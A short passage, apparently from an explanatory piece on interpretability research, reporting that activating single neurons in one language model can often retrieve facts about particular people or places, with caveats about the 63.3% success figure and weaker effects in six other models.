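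The 63.3% is probably somewhat too high, since the researchers chose the strength of activation separately for each name and tested only neurons that had passed the first experiment. But the gap between that and 1.8% is far too large for those choices to explain. In this model, activating a single neuron can often retrieve facts about a particular person or place. The same search found candidate neurons in six other models, but intervening on them had weaker and less consistent effects.
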